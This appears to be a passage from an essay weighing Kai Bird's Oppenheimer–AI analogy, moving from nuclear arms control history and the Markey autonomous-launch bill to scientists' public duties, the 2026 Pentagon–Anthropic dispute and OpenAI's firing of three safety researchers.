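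The Soviet evidence suggests that in 1946 it would not. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* draws on cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. They show that the Soviet position shifted somewhat in November, when Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies under the Security Council after a Soviet scientist warned that Moscow appeared to oppose any verification. But Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, months before the Acheson–Lilienthal report, and he wanted to deny the Americans any political gain from their monopoly. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

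Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would have looked to Stalin like a threat to his country's survival. Many American officials were also reluctant to make a deal, because they saw the bomb as their answer to the larger Soviet army. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better policymaking would have rescued the plan, and think only unlikely events, such as Stalin dying in 1945, might have done so. Oppenheimer reached a similar verdict. In a January 1948 statement that Summerscales (2026) quotes in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, he called Soviet non-cooperation "a most essential part of a true answer", though he also blamed the United States for not talking to Soviet leaders at the highest level.

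The hydrogen bomb supports Bird's argument better. In October 1949 the AEC's General Advisory Committee, chaired by Oppenheimer, unanimously opposed a crash programme. He and five other members thought the bomb might become a weapon of genocide and wanted the United States to hold back whatever the Soviet Union did. The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They argued that a test could probably be detected from a distance, so the pledge did not need inspectors on Soviet soil, which had been the great obstacle in 1946.

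Truman never tried it. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, later wrote that Stalin would have taken American restraint as either a trick or a sign of weakness. He was probably right about Stalin. But Stalin died in March 1953, and his successors might have responded differently to an offer that required little sacrifice and was fairly easy to check. So it is fair to say that the United States passed up a chance worth taking, but much harder to believe that listening to Oppenheimer would have prevented the arms race.

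### How far AI resembles the bomb

Nolan, who did much to popularise the comparison, doubted this part of it. In an interview in the summer of 2023, he pointed out that the first bombs took $2 billion and thousands of workers. He said it is relatively easy to spot a country building nuclear weapons because they are so difficult to build, but he didn't believe this was true of AI.

Wright (2023) argues in *AI's Oppenheimer moment* that private companies and small research teams do most of the work on AI, so governments would need detailed and intrusive monitoring to enforce any agreement. They would also need what he calls "organic transparency", the informal knowledge that countries gain about each other through trade, cultural exchange and joint research. The United States and the Soviet Union signed arms control treaties while they were bitter enemies, but Wright thinks controlling AI will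 take better relations between the great powers than a cold war allows.

Both men describe nuclear verification as it eventually became. In 1946 Oppenheimer and his colleagues thought inspection was hopeless as a main safeguard, and the Soviet test of 1949 surprised most American intelligence analysts. Summerscales credits satellites, seismic monitoring and air sampling with breaking the deadlock over inspectors in later decades. Verification of AI might improve in the same way. Advanced chips could be the equivalent of uranium, since the largest models need enormous numbers of them, in data centres that are hard to hide. Much of the work Hatz reviews is about controlling who gets the chips.

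The 1946 plan also shows the risk of basing controls on a material's scarcity. The consultants believed that usable uranium was rare, but by the 1950s geologists had found plenty. They also hoped to "denature" nuclear fuel, treating it so that nobody could easily make a bomb from it, but this didn't work. Methods that train powerful models with fewer chips could weaken chip controls, just as the new deposits weakened the uranium monopoly.

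Zaidi and Dafoe point to another difference, which better monitoring would not remove. A country that can be sure of striking back after a nuclear attack gains little from more warheads, so it can accept a limit. But they see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being an advantage. A government that believes this will be tempted to cheat even when its chances of being caught are high.

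Hatz, who reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, thinks the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it also shows what is unlikely to work. One of those works, by Boudreaux and colleagues, finds that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other. If AI follows that pattern, the leading country won't get an agreement that preserves its lead, and serious limits will have to wait until its rivals catch up. That would be a bleak outcome for Bird and others who hope to regulate early.

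Proposals for international AI bodies have mostly been modelled on the IAEA. Altman, the executive Bird recommended to politicians, suggested one with two OpenAI colleagues in May 2023, and was more specific on this subject than Bird. Governments have so far built something weaker. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but gave neither any power to inspect data centres. Technology executives were still urging the UN to act in September 2026, as Barrett (2026) reports in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. Signore Galilei's June 2026 blog post, *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes*, concludes from the Baruch Plan that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. The history supports that, though partial measures also left room for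 an arms race and several new nuclear powers.

### The bill Bird endorsed

Bird endorsed the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023, which Senator Markey had introduced on 1 May with Senators Warren, Merkley and Sanders. It would have barred the government from spending federal money to launch a nuclear weapon, or choose its targets, with an autonomous system that was not under "meaningful human control". Pentagon policy already required a human in such decisions, Fox News reported, so the bill would mainly have stopped a future administration from dropping that requirement.

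This is a very small part of regulating AI. The bill placed no duty on companies and applied only to the American government. It would not have slowed the development of any model, and it needed no verification, because Congress would have been restricting its own armed forces. Sanders went much further in September 2026, when he unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a cabinet-level department to police the AI industry.

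Markey also offered the text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, but the ban never became law, and AGORA, a database of AI legislation, lists the bill as defunct. Congress instead adopted a weaker measure in the defence act of December 2024, a statement of policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. In 2026 senators were working on a wider rule, a provision Senator Mark Kelly added to that year's defence bill that would keep humans in authority over all lethal force, according to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*.

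In November 2024 President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, also affirmed the principle behind Markey's bill, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Relations between the two countries were poor at the time, which suggests that Wright's condition does not apply to every agreement on AI, although this one was only a statement, with no means of checking compliance. The Hitavada's *Urge China to keep humans over AI in nukes, say US lawmakers* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Markey and Representative Ted Lieu asked President Trump to seek a commitment from Xi on the same point.

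## What AI scientists owe the public, and whose advice to trust

Bird wants scientists to help the public debate AI regulation, whatever form it takes. He told Live Science that the country needs more Oppenheimers "who are willing to speak the hard truths" about fitting science into human life. In his op-ed, which the Oman Observer carried, he says Oppenheimer was right to use his influence against the arms race, although he lost his place in government for it. Bird thinks scientists have a duty to use their expertise and fame to explain hard choices, even if they suffer personally for doing so.

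He doesn't say why scientists in particular should bear this duty. Physics World's *Nobel Prize winner calls for ethics oath* reports a reason the mathematician Michael Atiyah gave at a Pugwash meeting in London. Atiyah argued that scientists have a duty to tell others about dangers in their work because they can interpret complex data that most people cannot. On this reasoning, the duty belongs to the people who understand a particular danger. A famous scientist from another field may get a hearing because of their fame, but has no more of a duty than anyone else.

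### Speaking, refusing and advising

A scientist can speak out about a technology while continuing to build it, as Altman does. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, decided he had to stop building. He had joined the project because he feared a German bomb. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls General Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, then America's allies. When it became clear late that year that Germany had abandoned its own project, Rotblat asked to leave.

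The head of intelligence at Los Alamos responded with a thick dossier accusing Rotblat of being a Soviet spy. After Rotblat refuted its details, the intelligence chief conceded that it was worthless, but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. The official story was that Rotblat was worried about his wife in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944.

Rotblat asked other scientists why they had stayed. Most often they said they were curious whether their calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives, and others feared damaging their careers. He believed that these scientists, who at least had a social conscience, were a minority, and that most were content to let others decide how to use their work.

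Rotblat's departure from Los Alamos did not slow the bomb and, because he had to hide his reasons, it could not persuade anyone else to leave. He had far more influence later as a speaker and organiser, mainly through the Pugwash conferences, with which he shared the Nobel Peace Prize. In *Nobel Peace Prize Acceptance Speech*, Rotblat (1995) said that whistleblowing should become part of the scientist's ethos, even though it may bring reprisals. He also quoted an appeal by Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, for scientists everywhere to stop working on weapons of mass destruction. Rotblat thought this would end the arms race if all scientists complied. That condition would be just as hard to meet in AI, where several companies are competing and a researcher who resigns from one does not affect the others.

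Oppenheimer preferred to give private advice from inside the government. Bird tends to treat private advice and public speech as parts of the same job, but they can conflict because officials confide in advisers who keep secrets. When Oppenheimer wrote about the arms race in *Foreign Affairs* in July 1953, he had to leave out the size of the stockpiles, which would have made his case. AI researchers face a similar conflict, because the people who know most about a company's unreleased models usually work there and have agreed to keep its secrets.

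### Oppenheimer in 1945

Until August 1945 Oppenheimer was not the kind of scientist Bird is asking for. That June he served on a panel of four physicists who advised the government on how to use the bomb. Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945), in *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee*, recommended telling Russia, France and China about the weapon before it was used. But they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war, and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". Oppenheimer signed for the panel. The panel had recommended military use, yet it ended the report by saying that scientists have "no claim to special competence" in the political, social and military problems of atomic power.

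Scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, writing as the Committee on Political and Social Problems, were just as modest about their expertise but came to the opposite conclusion. In *The "Franck Report"* (1945), they said they did not presume to speak with authority on national policy, but that scientists could no longer disclaim responsibility for how people used their discoveries, because the dangers were so much greater than before. They proposed a demonstration of the bomb followed by an ultimatum to Japan. The writer Jennet Conant, whose grandfather helped oversee the Manhattan Project, writes in Alta that when Leo Szilard tried to circulate a petition to the government, Oppenheimer forbade him to distribute it at Los Alamos.

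An interviewer at Live Science pointed out to Bird that Oppenheimer had pitied the people of Hiroshima in the same week that he gave the military precise instructions for exploding the bomb above them. Bird called this a sign of Oppenheimer's ambivalence. He also said that in the spring of 1945 Oppenheimer had reassured uneasy colleagues by telling them that the world had to see the bomb's power in the war, or both sides would have nuclear weapons in the next one. Bird thought the argument was interesting but "also a rationalization".

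According to Bird's op-ed, Oppenheimer never regretted his work at Los Alamos. Conant writes that less than a month after the bombs fell, he was sorry about the position he had taken on what part scientists should play. Both can be true, since he could be glad to have built the bomb and still wish he had said more about its use. He is an awkward model for AI scientists, though, because he began speaking in public only after the government had used the weapon. Wartime secrecy excuses much of that delay, but it did not oblige him to block Szilard's petition. Researchers at AI companies have to worry about confidentiality agreements but not wartime secrecy, so they have less excuse for waiting.

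### Altman, Thorne and Kaku

Bird says politicians should listen more to Sam Altman and the physicists Kip Thorne and Michio Kaku. Thorne shared a Nobel Prize for detecting gravitational waves. Kaku works on string theory and is well known for his popular books and television programmes. Both physicists are good at explaining science, but neither is an expert on AI. In August 2023 Kaku told CNN that chatbots were glorified tape recorders that splice together snippets of what people have written. That description has held up poorly, and a politician who relied on it would have been poorly prepared for how AI developed afterwards.

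Altman knows about AI, but he runs a company that regulation would affect. He told the Senate in May 2023 that he owned no shares in OpenAI, though his power and reputation depended on the company. At that hearing he asked Congress to license the most powerful models. The following month *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken parts of the EU's draft AI Act. So when Bird recommended him in July 2023, there was already reason to treat his advice on regulation with caution. Bird could instead have named Yoshua Bengio, a university professor who had spent his career on AI and didn't run an AI company.

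Kim and Lesher objected to this kind of deference that same month, though they were answering technology executives and did not mention Bird. They thought OpenAI's proposal for an international AI agency would help the largest companies become monopolies. They argued that executives racing to build larger models resemble Teller more than Oppenheimer, and saw a closer parallel to Oppenheimer in Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, the leaders of Google's Ethical AI team, who lost their jobs in 2020 and 2021 after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of ever-larger language models. Kim and Lesher argued that Google used a breach of its pre-publication rules as a flimsy pretext, much as the AEC had used the Chevalier affair. Google said that Gebru had resigned, that the paper ignored relevant research, and that Mitchell had broken security rules by copying confidential files out of the company.

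Their contrast between patriotic physicists and greedy AI companies is too simple. By Rotblat's account, many of the physicists stayed at Los Alamos out of curiosity or concern for their careers. There was also money in nuclear weapons after the war. In *Strange Stability*, Matias (2026) discusses a book by the historian Benjamin Wilson about Cold War experts who advised the government and campaigned for arms control while working privately for weapons makers. One of them, Bethe, became famous as an independent critic along with another physicist, Richard Garwin, after they wrote a magazine article against a weapon. According to Wilson, their first draft had supported the weapon, and both had contracts with weapons makers at the time. This history supports the worry about advisers with a financial stake, and suggests that politicians should also ask university scientists who pays them.

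Bird's best reply is that the builders know things outsiders do not. Companies see their models months before release, and they know which experiments failed and what dangerous behaviour testers found. Oppenheimer was worth hearing on the hydrogen bomb partly because he had helped build the atomic bomb. Politicians who heard only from people with no connection to the companies would often be relying on old information.

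That is a good reason to ask Altman what his models can do and how they fail, but a much weaker reason to trust his opinion on which rules his company should face. Matias wants universities, nonprofits, governments and auditing firms to provide stable jobs for independent evaluators of AI, as they already do for evaluators of medicines and cars. With enough access to the companies' models, those evaluators could give politicians much of the information they now have to get from executives.

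### Who should decide on use

A more basic objection is that elected governments should decide how to use a powerful technology, whatever its makers think. Erik Torenberg (2026) made this argument in March in *AI's Oppenheimer Moment*, written for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). He asks readers to imagine that a private company had built the atomic bomb and offered it to Truman in 1945 with a switch that disarmed it near cities. The company would keep its own arsenal and could turn the switch off. Torenberg concedes that the American government may not always be the best steward of new inventions, but he says the government's critics have to explain why someone else deserves that power.

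He was writing about a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to agree. If it didn't, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. He might instead use emergency powers to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

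The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and could choose another supplier. But he argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that mass surveillance at home was incompatible with democratic values. DW reported that the Pentagon's spokesman said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with the company.

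Two courts have since reached opposite results on separate designations made under different laws. In August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech. She found that officials wanted to "make a public example" of the company, and noted that the day after the formal designation, a Pentagon official had written "we are very close here" about a contract. In September an appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. The majority found that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing national security tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The court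 had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case.

Torenberg's firm has invested in OpenAI, which announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of Anthropic's exclusion, and in the weapons maker Anduril. That financial interest is a reason to read him carefully, but others without such investments make the same argument. The America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington case. One of its fellows said in an institute statement that companies may decline the government's business but cannot expect a private veto over lawful military operations.

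In the real dispute, unlike in the thought experiment, Anthropic had no switch to control. Judge Lin found that the company could not see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon was running it. Its restrictions were terms in a contract. Hegseth had also told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers. A company that refuses to supply a weapon has little power over the government when its rivals will sell one. Torenberg's argument would be much stronger if a single company pulled far ahead of the others.

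The argument also does little to weaken Bird's position, because he asks politicians to listen to scientists and leaves the decision to the politicians. It is more of a problem for people who refuse, as Rotblat did, and especially for a company that refuses on behalf of all its employees. One of Amodei's two objections depends on whether Claude is reliable enough to choose targets, a technical question on which its makers have special knowledge. In an email to the Pentagon that Lin quotes, Amodei said Anthropic's proposals came from understanding "how these particular models behave". The other objection depends on whether the government should be free to assemble a detailed picture of any citizen's life. That is mostly a political question, and an AI executive's opinion on it is one among many.

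In both Anthropic's case and the 1954 hearing, the government called a critic a security risk after a disagreement over policy. Lin's finding, which the Washington court's ruling leaves in some doubt, is close to what the energy secretary concluded about Oppenheimer in 2022. But Anthropic is a large company defending its contracts as well as its principles, and it won a ruling from an independent judge in six months, while the decision against Oppenheimer stood for 68 years. Bird has not made this comparison, since the dispute began after his last known remark on AI.

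### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust", the Associated Press reported. The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the firings had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

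Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what they had permission to share. Both sides may have a point, as in the 1954 case, when Oppenheimer's enemies wanted to be rid of him and he had lied to security officers.

A company has less power over a critic than a government does. OpenAI could take away the researchers' jobs and their access to its models, but it could not stop them from working elsewhere in AI. The AEC's decision shut Oppenheimer out of secret nuclear work. But the constitutional right to free speech, which Anthropic relied on in court, protects people from the government and generally not from a private employer. Oppenheimer also had lawyers and witnesses, and the AEC published a long transcript that historians later used to show how unfair the hearing had been. Employees fired by a company may get nothing comparable unless they sue.

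California does give AI workers some protection. Under SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, developers of the most advanced models may not punish employees responsible for managing critical safety risks if they report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the law's other rules or a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe created by the company. The law defines catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also offer an anonymous way to report concerns internally. If a fired employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove that it would have fired them anyway. An older California law protects workers in any industry who report what they reasonably believe to be illegal conduct.

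These laws protect reports to government authorities and to certain people inside the company. Neither law covers reports to a private evaluator such as METR, so the three researchers might have to show that they had also raised their concerns through a protected channel. The laws also don't cover an employee who takes a warning about AI to a newspaper, which is much closer to what Bird is asking scientists to do.
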